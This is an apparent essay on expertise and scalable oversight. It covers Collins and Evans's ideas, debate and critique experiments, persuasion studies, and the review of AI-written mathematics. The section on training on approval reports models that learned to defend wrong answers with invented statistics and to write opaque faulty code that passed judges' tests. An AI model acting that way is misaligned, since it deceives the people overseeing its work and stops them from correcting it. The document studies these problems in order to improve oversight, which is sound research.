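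Weber was still running a detector in 1987, so lack of practice cannot explain his mistake. He was also still in contact with the other physicists, who had told him that he was wrong. His hands-on experience may even have made him more confident. Someone who keeps practising an old method learns a lot about it, but may not learn that the rest of the field has found a better one.

Weinel proposes that policymakers recognise such cases by asking whether the relevant specialists are still arguing about the claim. By 1992, gravitational-wave physicists had stopped arguing about Weber's claim. A well-connected outsider could find this out, but the test works only if the specialists settled the argument correctly.

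All three scientists are famous partly because they were wrong. The many elderly scientists who went on judging their fields sensibly rarely become case studies, so these examples do not show how common the problem is.

### Comparing the harm

On present evidence, never having practised harms judgement the most of the four conditions. It is the only one for which researchers have directly compared people's judgements and found a large difference. Professional basketball players predicted free throws much better than a group of watchers that included former players, and adolescents learned to read a volleyball server's body by practising but not by watching. The difference may be much smaller for code or proofs.

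Disuse seems to harm people least when they once knew the work well. Bahrick's subjects kept much of their Spanish for decades, and Casner's pilots nearly always noticed a faulty instrument. The Polish colonoscopy result is evidence against this, but the Norwegian study found no lasting loss. Too few studies isolate the effect of losing contact to place it in the ranking.

For former practitioners, outdated knowledge is probably a greater danger than forgetting, though the evidence consists mainly of individual cases. A programmer who has forgotten how to do something usually knows that she has forgotten and can look it up. If her knowledge is out of date, she may confidently reject a sound program, or approve one with a kind of flaw that did not exist when she was working. The longer she has been away, the more she resembles someone who never practised, because a person who stopped programming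 in 2026 will never have written code with tools adopted in 2030.

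## Large language models as interactional experts

Someone who has never practised a field can still learn to talk about it fluently, and a large language model seems to do this in every field. Developers train such a model on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. The text includes far more physics than any physicist could read, but the training includes no practice at laboratory tasks such as aligning a mirror. In 2007 Selinger challenged Collins to show how something without a body could become fluent in any language, and language models now look like an answer. If fluency is enough for sound technical judgement, as Collins and Evans hold, a model should be a special interactional expert in almost everything and a useful reviewer of work it could not do itself.

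Collins and Evans trace the idea of interactional expertise, though not the term, to earlier debates about AI. But Collins does not accept that language models have this expertise. He argues that they learn from the wrong source and miss the stages of human upbringing that come before technical talk.

### Text without an upbringing

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) grants that language models come closer to human socialisation than earlier AI programs did. Those programs followed rules that programmers had extracted from experts, whereas a language model can pick up a changing language from examples. He also maintains that language in some sense "contains practice", and both points seem to favour the models.

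Collins's objection concerns where and when a language model learns. In his scheme, children first learn spoken language and basic moral ideas at home. At school they learn to write and encounter technical concepts, and some later join a profession. A language model starts most of the way through the school stage, with whatever is on the internet. Collins speculates that a child gets her first idea of truth from hearing her parents always call an object by the same name. A model instead gets every opinion at once, and people with the oddest opinions often post the most.

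Collins does not think that consciousness would solve this problem. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and learns about the world only from the internet, and argues that this child would not form a stable picture of the world either. Developers try to fix the problem afterwards by having people rank a model's answers and training the model towards the higher-ranked ones. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation.

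When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six of his books. One had a wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of other people's books. A referee called the paper outdated because a later version had not made these mistakes. Collins answered that the developers might only have added a check against lists of real books, and that critics should ask how any improvement came about. A lower error rate is useful to someone choosing a reviewer however the developers achieved it, but the method still matters because a check on book titles would not catch an invented theorem.

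Collins admits that he would have no hope of passing an imitation game on the technology of AI, and in a footnote he wishes he understood the transformer, the design behind current language models. By the standard he and Evans apply to others, he is an outsider to the field. He instead claims authority as an expert on human knowledge. That expertise supports his claims about how people learn, but gives less support to his claims about what a model cannot learn from text.

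In June 2026 Collins and Evans published a longer comparison, written with Paul Newbury and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University. According to Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), they identify 13 kinds of failure and trace them all to one main cause, the sources from which models get their information. Three are failures of reflexivity, which means assessing one's own expertise before making a claim. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

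The researchers argue that schooling gives people a "classroom sensibility", which includes knowing when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. Models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer even without a reliable basis. This would be a serious fault in a reviewer. The coaches and journalists who predicted basketball shots showed a similar tendency. But the researchers illustrate each of the 13 failures with an example, which shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

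### How physicists dismissed a fringe paper

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, begin from a paper that Collins sent to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. The paper questioned whether the standard detectors, in which light travels through a vacuum, could detect the waves. Its author was a physics professor. One of the group remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they recognised the paper as fringe science and chose not to study it.

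Collins compiled eight grounds for this decision. The first comes from his own understanding of how science works, and the other seven come from the physicists' replies. The second column of the table is a rough assessment of what a model might find in writing.

| Ground for ignoring the paper | Possible written trace |
|---|---|
| Scientific training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | Indirect, in which journals they cite |
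| Tacit aspects of its style | Many examples of mainstream and fringe papers |
| They had never heard of the journal | Few citations from mainstream papers |
| They had never heard of the author | Few mentions by other physicists |
| They had never met this article, or a similar one by him | His list of publications |
| He had little record of scientific accomplishment | His publications and their citations |
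| The journal and paper drew on the same small circle of authors | Citation patterns |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, long past its sell-by date | Published replies to earlier attacks |

Collins and Thorne consider nearly all of these grounds tacit. Someone could build an index of self-citation, but it would be hard to know what score should disqualify a paper, and they wonder whether their own article, which cites Collins heavily, would fail. Physicists learn to make such judgements during their training and then in small, closed groups of specialists, mostly through conversations that models have no access to.

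An early type of carbon dioxide laser shows how knowledge can exist in speech before it appears in print. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams would naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Those who had talked to a successful group tended to mount it upside down above the electrode, as that group did, which kept one lead short. Scientists did not widely understand why a short lead mattered, or describe it in writing, until later. A model trained on the early papers would not have learned to mount the capacitor this way, nor would a person who had only read them. On Collins and Evans's ladder, the model would have primary source knowledge, the level at which Mbeki misjudged AZT.

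The argument is strongest where specialists talk in private and write little down. It is weaker for programming, because programmers debate many technical questions in public bug reports and in comments on proposed changes. Collins and Thorne treat emails as a continuation of conversation between people who already know each other. For a model, the argument depends on whether specialists' exchanges reach its training data, and in some fields many of their informal exchanges do.

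They also concede that a model might arrive by chance at criteria like the physicists', because fringe ideas could be statistically improbable given the written record. They object that such statistics would rule out all innovation. But the physicists ran a similar risk, and one of them acknowledged the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein". None of the eight grounds identifies a particular error in the paper. The physicists were mostly judging its author and its journal, which was a sensible use of their time but not the kind of review that finds mistakes. Collins and Thorne do not report giving the paper to any model, so it is unclear whether a model would have taken it more seriously.

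Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model answered that they do not. Collins and Thorne expect models to do well on this kind of question, because scientists settled it years ago and wrote a great deal about it. They plan to keep asking, because a US government initiative on autism could change the published literature. If the models' answers change too, that would be good evidence of how far models depend on the written record.

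Collins and Thorne imagine a model that joins the gravitational-wave community and learns from its talk, as Collins did over 45 years. They think it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, which Collins also lacks. This narrows the claim that fluency is enough for sound technical judgement, since even Collins's fluency apparently did not equip him to judge as the physicists do. It also makes the models look less exceptional, because people who learned only by talking have the same gap.

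### Other meanings of tacit knowledge

Whether a model can have tacit knowledge depends partly on the definition. Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that models can acquire it in the sense of the philosopher Martin Davies, for whom it consists of implicitly represented rules that causally affect behaviour. Researchers could look for such rules inside a network. Collective tacit knowledge, in Collins's sense, belongs to a community, so finding the rules would not show that a model shares it, and Budding and Collins could both be right. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) discusses both positions and agrees with Collins and Thorne that collective tacit knowledge belongs to communities.

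Some critics would not even call models fluent. *Large Models of What?* (2024) warns against mistaking an engineering achievement for mastery of human language. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, accepts that models capture "cultural intelligence" from text, but suggests that they make mistakes because they lack bodily experience. In his example, a model may recommend glue on pizza because it has never tasted glue. Collins and Evans's separation principle points to a different explanation, since a person who has never tasted glue can learn from talk that it does not belong on a pizza, and a model should be able to learn this from text.

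### The Monty Hall problem after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne's main experiment uses the well-known Monty Hall puzzle. One of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A game-show contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to B. She should switch, because A still has a one-in-three chance of holding the car, which leaves a two-in-three chance for B.

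In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the boxes had glass doors. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later, models answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed Fraser's version online, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

To try something new, in late April 2025 Collins and Thorne told 20 models that the survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game. All 20 recommended switching to B, and none mentioned that a survivor might prefer the goat. Collins and Thorne then explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people and asked them the same question. They received 14 replies and discarded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all mentioned that a goat might be worth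 more than a car after the apocalypse.

Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference. Even if the discarded replies count as failures, 10 of 14 people thought about the value of the goat and none of the 20 models did. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the people had just heard the standard answer and the models had not. For the people, a second question that added only an apocalypse was a strong hint that the apocalypse mattered. Half of the models were also versions of ChatGPT or Gemini, so the panel was less varied than one would expect from its size.

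The people were worse than the models at calculating the odds. A contestant who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one, but two of the ten people put the chances at 50:50. The people noticed that the aim might have changed, while the models calculated correctly for the usual aim. A reviewer needs to notice such changes and also calculate correctly. A model that assumes the usual aim might confirm that a program calculates a discount correctly without checking whether the customer was entitled to one.

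The glass doors are a better test than the apocalypse because only one answer is sensible. Collins and Thorne report two similar puzzles by Nikhil Anand. In one, somebody puts a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope. GPT-4o gave a 50% chance that the cat would be alive the next day, which is the stock answer to Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. In the other, a farmer has to take a single goat across a river, and the model proposed needless return trips from a harder version of the puzzle. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, meaning that the large amount of text about the standard problem outweighs the detail that makes the new one different.

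### Better models or a better written record

Collins and Thorne's central claim is that models seem to get cleverer only because people get cleverer and write down what they have worked out. Elsewhere they make a much weaker claim, that they have identified a class of improvements that depend mainly on the written record, and they say they do not deny that a model's design, scale and training can improve it. Their evidence is compatible with the weaker claim but does not establish even that, because they did not trace how models came to solve the glass-door puzzle.

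One of Collins and Thorne's own observations counts against the stronger claim. Collins tried a version with opaque doors in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly, although it seems unlikely that many people had written about that version. Collins and Thorne accept that how ChatGPT did this "remains a puzzle".

The apocalypse results were a year old when Collins and Thorne published them in April 2026, and developers have released newer models since. Trying the same question on those models would settle little, because Collins and Thorne could count either a pass or a failure as support for their view. They predict that later models will pass because the puzzle will have entered the written record.

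Unpublished puzzles would be more informative. Researchers could write 200 of them, keep them secret and give them to each new generation of models. If the pass rate stayed at 20% while models mastered the published puzzles, Collins and Thorne would have a strong case. If it rose to 80%, they would have to argue that people had written down the general method for solving such puzzles, which is much closer to saying that the models had learned to reason. Half the puzzles should contain an odd detail that makes no difference. Otherwise a model could pass by treating every oddity as important, and such a model would raise many false alarms as a reviewer.

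### Whether models practise

The description of models as fluent non-practitioners no longer fits every field, because developers now also train them by trial and error. In programming, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and the developers adjust the model to make whatever led to success more likely. Collins describes similar training in chess, where a machine improves by playing millions of games against itself. A model trained this way can write more failed programs than the total number McCreary wrote in 25 years, and learning from code that fails is one way practice could plausibly improve a reviewer's judgement.

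McCreary's AI system also wrote code that went into a real project, which fits the definition of contributory expertise. Collins and Thorne accept that computers can contribute to what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. Programming resembles hypernormal science when tests define success, but less so when somebody has to decide what the program should do.

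*faking versus making*, an essay that applies Collins's distinction to AI, draws a similar line. It suggests that in mathematics, a model may be able to derive new theorems from what it has read by following the axioms, but that the difference between interactional and contributory expertise matters more in fields where authorities disagree and later work overturns earlier results.

One model could therefore be a contributory expert in routine programming and have only read about nursing. Its practice may also be narrower than a person's. If training checks only whether a program runs, the model gets no feedback on whether another programmer could maintain it. An agent that runs its code and sees it fail can fix that program at once. But unlike a junior programmer, who would remember the failure, it carries nothing over to the next project unless the system keeps a record or the developers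 use the episode in training.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to print and internet search, which let people use information that others have accumulated. This is close to Collins and Thorne's conclusion that the intelligence is in the humans. The comparison fits training by trial and error less well, because the model learns partly from its own attempts, although people still choose the tasks and decide what counts as success.

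### Models as evaluators

Large language models now both produce work and judge it, including their own. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) gives some idea of how well they judge their own work. In the study, eight models attempted an open-ended task, reflected on their work and tried again. On average, 23% of the first attempts passed and 45% passed after reflection. The researchers found no significant differences between the models, and no method of reflection stopped every model from repeating earlier failures.

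If models were much better at evaluating than at producing, they might be expected to find and fix most of their own flaws. The study casts some doubt on such a gap but does not rule it out, since a model could recognise a flaw and be unable to repair it. If a model kept the 23% of its pieces that were sound and redid the rest no more skilfully than before, about 41% would pass (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23). Much of an improvement to 45% could therefore come just from identifying which pieces to redo, whether the model or someone else did so.

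The researchers also compared how people and models sorted the failures into categories, and found moderate agreement. The usual measure is κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a person and a model each reject 10 of 100 pieces of work, and five of the rejections coincide. They agree on 90 pieces, but the model passes half of what the person rejected. Two judges who each rejected 10% at random would agree on about 82 pieces, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, which researchers conventionally call moderate.

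Using models as evaluators can also bias research on what models can do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes studies in which models put experts' tacit knowledge into words to help respond to students' mistakes. Models wrote the responses in the first study, and human novices wrote them in the second. If this works, a model could put into writing some of what newcomers now learn by talking to practitioners. But language models also scored the responses for usefulness and caring. In replications with Claude models, the same model drew out the experts' knowledge, wrote every response except the experts' own, and judged them all. A model biased toward its own writing style would score its own responses highly whether or not they helped anyone.

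The researchers had a different model, Grok, rescore the original responses. This guards against a bias specific to one model, but not against biases that models share. Testing whether the students stopped making their mistakes would be an outcome check that does not depend on any model's biases.

Models can share blind spots as well as tastes. All 20 models given the apocalypse puzzle overlooked the value of the goat, even though they came from about ten companies. A model reviewing another's answer would probably have approved it. Any of the ten people, including the two who got the odds wrong, would have been a more useful second reviewer.

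## Experiments with judges who know less than the AI

The ten people who thought about the value of a goat needed only common sense, but someone deciding whether a model's answer about drug doses is right needs more. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. The problem is awkward to study because scoring the judges requires someone who knows the right answers.

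### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts or anything they have written. Once the ordinary people are satisfied with the answers, the experts check them. Cotra's example was a group with no medical training trying to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both medical research and a lot of medical misinformation. If a method for getting reliable answers passed the experts' checks on many tasks, people might reasonably use it where no expert could check.

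Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of the experts. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions, first while chatting with a model and then, on different questions, alone. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about a story of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes to consult it, which was too short to read it all.

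| Correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model did alone. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between, which one participant said kept the model from "inventing plausible context to sell the answer to me". These methods don't require knowing the subject and are closer to what Collins and Evans call discrimination.

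But participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which of their methods worked, which an overseer of real work often can't do. Bowman and colleagues also hired only five people for each task and dropped one from each group for doing too well without the model. Including the dropped participants would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%.

On the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they began slightly underconfident and ended slightly overconfident. Even when the group's combined answer reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

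### Half an hour with a search engine

In 2023, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The skilled non-experts who tried the questions could use the whole web, unlike Bowman's unaided participants, who could not look anything up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts averaged more than 30 minutes per question and got 34% right, where guessing would have given 25%. People with doctorates in the relevant field, or studying for them, got 65%.

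If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. In half an hour of searching, a person can at best pick up some of what Collins and Evans call primary source knowledge, which helped very little on these questions.

The experts' score rises to 74% without the questions they later recognised as flawed, but they still got about a quarter of the rest wrong. A single expert would therefore be an unreliable check on the non-experts' verdicts in a sandwiching experiment on questions like these.

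### Critiques and debates

The GPQA non-experts had to find the answers themselves. A judge may do better if someone else points out a possible error and she only has to decide whether the objection is right.

A model can supply such objections as written critiques. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. Whether critiques remain effective as models grow therefore depends on which effect is larger.

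The judge must still tell good objections from bad ones. Suppose a critic model alleges a serious error in 70% of flawed programs and in 30% of sound ones. A judge who believes every allegation will miss 30% of the flawed programs and wrongly reject 30% of the sound ones. If she can recognise two thirds of the false allegations without dismissing any true ones, she will wrongly reject only 10% of the sound programs. Judging objections that others have found may suit interactional experts particularly well, since Collins could press Spero's objection against Barish although he had not found it himself.

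A debate adds a reply to the critique. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy matters in its own right because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

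*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. Its 21 human judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not see. They were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser, and 88% with a debate. In earlier research, people who could read the story scored 89%. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference.

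Debate almost closed the gap, but the judges lacked only information. They read well enough to have become experts on the story in an hour. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot. If a non-programmer were judging code, a verified quotation would show that a line is in the program, but not whether it is a mistake.

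*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and science. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

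So beating a single adviser is a weak test, partly because the adviser is wrong so often. Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. On the text tasks with no hidden information, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have been right just as often. The judges agreed about as readily when the adviser was wrong as when it was right. When the model that chose its side faced an opponent in a debate, judges were somewhat less accurate if that model was right, but much better at noticing if it was wrong. That tradeoff is worthwhile if missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

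### Stronger debaters and human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts judged a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The ten topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

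Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, at 51% before and 49% after. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the final score was modest. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started below 50%, so part of its gain could have come from people who guessed both times and were unlucky only the first time. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

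Combining people's judgements helped more than having them discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. In groups that discussed the debate afterwards, accuracy stayed at about 62–63%. Weaker language models serving as judges did not benefit comparably from debate in most settings.

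A stronger model produced much less improvement than Khan's debaters did. Carro's debaters had no tool for verifying quotations, and each participant read just one short debate, whereas Khan's judges had weeks of practice and had passed a selection stage. Carro's topics also required outside knowledge that no story contained. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

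Other recent findings suggest limits to debate as models improve. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that, when nothing is hidden from the judge, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at recognising correct answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, one of which involved code with a hidden backdoor. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

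### Training on approval

The models in these debates argued for a wrong answer because researchers told them to. A model may also become good at defending wrong answers without anybody intending it. Developers often train models to give answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts the ratings. If people sometimes approve of convincing mistakes, this training rewards the model for making them.

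Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check each program, and could write and run tests. The table gives the judges' miss rates, which Wen's team calls false positive rates, and the share of all verdicts that were wrong.

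| | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after | Mistaken verdicts before | Mistaken verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings for this task | 41% | 65% | 43% | 59% |
| Reading, trained on general ratings | 47% | 70% | 41% | 48% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% | 31% | 46% |

The judges approved more of the answers, although the answers had barely improved. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra approvals were not due to laziness.

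The trained reading models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. One judge agreed with a model because its made-up statistics seemed to settle the question. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students had to rely on tests, and its faulty programs often passed every test they wrote. In one example, a judge accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58% but failed the judge's first test.

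A shortage of human ratings of code complicates the programming result. Wen's team instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the set, because students in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests. This reward matched a student's verdicts nearly as well as another student's verdicts did, but it was still a stand-in for human approval. A model trained on real correctness misled the judges far less often when it was wrong. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem if they can check outcomes during training, which isn't possible for every kind of work.

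Practice may have given the students a weakness. They often began by looking for a familiar mistake, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind. If training a model removes the mistakes practitioners know to look for and leaves the others, it could reduce their advantage over people who have never practised. Wen and colleagues could not test this because they did not compare judges of different ability.

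### Whether an explanation informs or only persuades

An explanation informs a judge if it raises her chance of accepting sound work more than her chance of accepting flawed work. If it raises both equally, it has only persuaded her. The single advisers in Kenton's experiment did little more than persuade, since the judges believed them about equally whether the advisers were right or wrong.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more skilled, but less accurate when a single adviser was more skilled. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with models as judges. Eloquence seems to help a judge when an equally eloquent opponent attacks the argument. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), using a single adviser may also encourage automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine.

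Models have become very skilled advocates. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first experiment, people discussed British policy questions with a model, a member of the public or an elite competitive debater. The debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's opinions by an average of 8.3 points out of 100, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. In a later experiment, a model raised donations to a children's charity by 21p out of a possible £1, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

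The models' advantage seems to have come from the number of claims they made. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length at human speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims a persuader made predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did.

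Listeners were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. A reviewer who feels that she has learned something from an AI system's explanation should not treat that feeling as evidence that the explanation is correct.

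These people were forming opinions about policy, though, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. They would probably have been more suspicious if they had been paid to review the model's work. Knowledge also gave a little protection. The models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured general knowledge of an issue, not expertise. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, but reviewers usually approve work much sooner than that.

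One remedy is to give the judge something she can check, as Khan's verified quotations did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out guarantees for a person who checks a model's claims, based on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Suppose a check lets through 10% of false claims and the person makes a mistake in carrying it out 5% of the time. Even if every such mistake lets a false claim through, she will accept at most 14.5% of false claims (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), however persuasive the model is. But somebody who understands the field may have to design the check.

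### Testing judges who are fluent but out of practice

Most of the judges in these experiments had neither interactional nor contributory expertise in what they judged. Bowman's and Carro's participants were mostly unfamiliar with the subjects, and the GPQA non-experts were skilled people working outside their fields. Khan's judges were more like a programmer who is not allowed to see the code than a manager who cannot read it. Only Wen's students clearly had some contributory expertise, and they were at a fairly early stage. None of these experiments studied, as a separate group, former practitioners like McCreary or people who had talked to practitioners for years without practising themselves.

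An experiment on programming could compare four groups:

- working programmers;
- former programmers who stopped at least five years ago but still talk to programmers;
- people who have worked alongside programmers for years but never programmed;
- educated people with no connection to programming.

A short imitation game could confirm that the second and third groups are fluent. Everyone would then review the same 40 AI-written changes, 20 of which contain a serious fault. The faults should be made by a model trained on approval, since errors that researchers plant may be easier to spot. Several experts with unlimited time would establish which changes were faulty, running the code where that could settle the matter. Half of the changes should use tools from the former programmers' working years and half newer ones, to separate forgetting from outdated knowledge.

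Researchers would also randomly assign reviewers to work alone, with the model's explanation, or with a critique from a second model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 40% and 50%, they would need about 385 verdicts on faulty changes from each group under each condition. Twenty reviewers would supply 400, but they would need more if reviewers varied a lot in ability. At ten minutes per change, each reviewer would work for nearly seven hours.

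The comparison between the second and third groups would matter most. If people who had never programmed missed more faults alone but caught up with a critique, they would mainly lack the ability to find errors, and a good critic model could make up for much of that. If the model's explanation raised their miss rate but not the former programmers', having once written code would seem to protect a reviewer from persuasion. An employer would then have reason to prefer a former programmer to a well-informed manager, even if both could discuss the code equally well.

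## Who can judge AI-produced mathematics, research and software

The judges in the oversight experiments answered questions whose answers researchers already knew. When an AI system claims to have proved an open conjecture, nobody has a known answer to compare it with, so people have to judge the claim with whatever checks are available. A computer can check every step of some proofs, and tests can check part of what a program does. Open-ended research allows few such checks, so its judges depend much more on knowing the subject.

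### What a Lean check establishes

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results, largely the work of a model it had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

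To formalise a proof in Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and each step of the argument as code. A small program then checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, so people count the sorries to see how much is missing. Quartz (2026) reported no sorries in ten proofs that OpenAI had released in August with a 249-page manuscript. An author could also assume the hard part as an extra axiom, but Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on.

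A proof that passes these checks is very unlikely to contain a logical gap, but the theorem may not be the one its author meant to prove. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a formal version required only one of the two numbers to be prime, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because 2 is prime and n = 2 + (n − 2). Real mismatches are usually subtler. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers in Lean, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it means on paper.

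Someone must also judge whether the theorem matters, because Lean checks proofs in the same way whatever the importance of the result. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how primes are distributed, has no zeros where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The same claim with 1 in place of 7/8 is a classical fact that students learn, and with 1/2 it is the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

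A theorem can also be true and important but already known. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts how Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found the solutions in ten existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". He could see this because he knew the literature. A Lean proof of each theorem would not have shown that it was already known.

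With Lean, the human judge therefore has much less to read, because she has to understand a statement and its definitions but can skip the argument. This might suit an interactional expert, who knows what specialists mean by a term and which results they care about, if she has also learned to read Lean. Researchers could test this by altering half of a set of formal statements and asking specialists and interactional experts to find the altered ones.

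### What mathematicians found in the manuscripts

More than half of the main results had no Lean proof, so people had to read them. OpenAI had acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness in specialised problems "is hard to establish without expert review". In August, OpenAI staff took responsibility for the correctness of the ten proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. With the October manuscripts, OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

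Errors soon appeared. OpenAI revised 14 papers and withdrew three others because of a mistaken sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that it found the problems in an internal audit. Lean catches this kind of mistake, so the faulty arguments had presumably not been checked with it. The 17 papers are about 2% of the total, but this counts only the errors that people had found, and some of the revisions concerned citations or wording.

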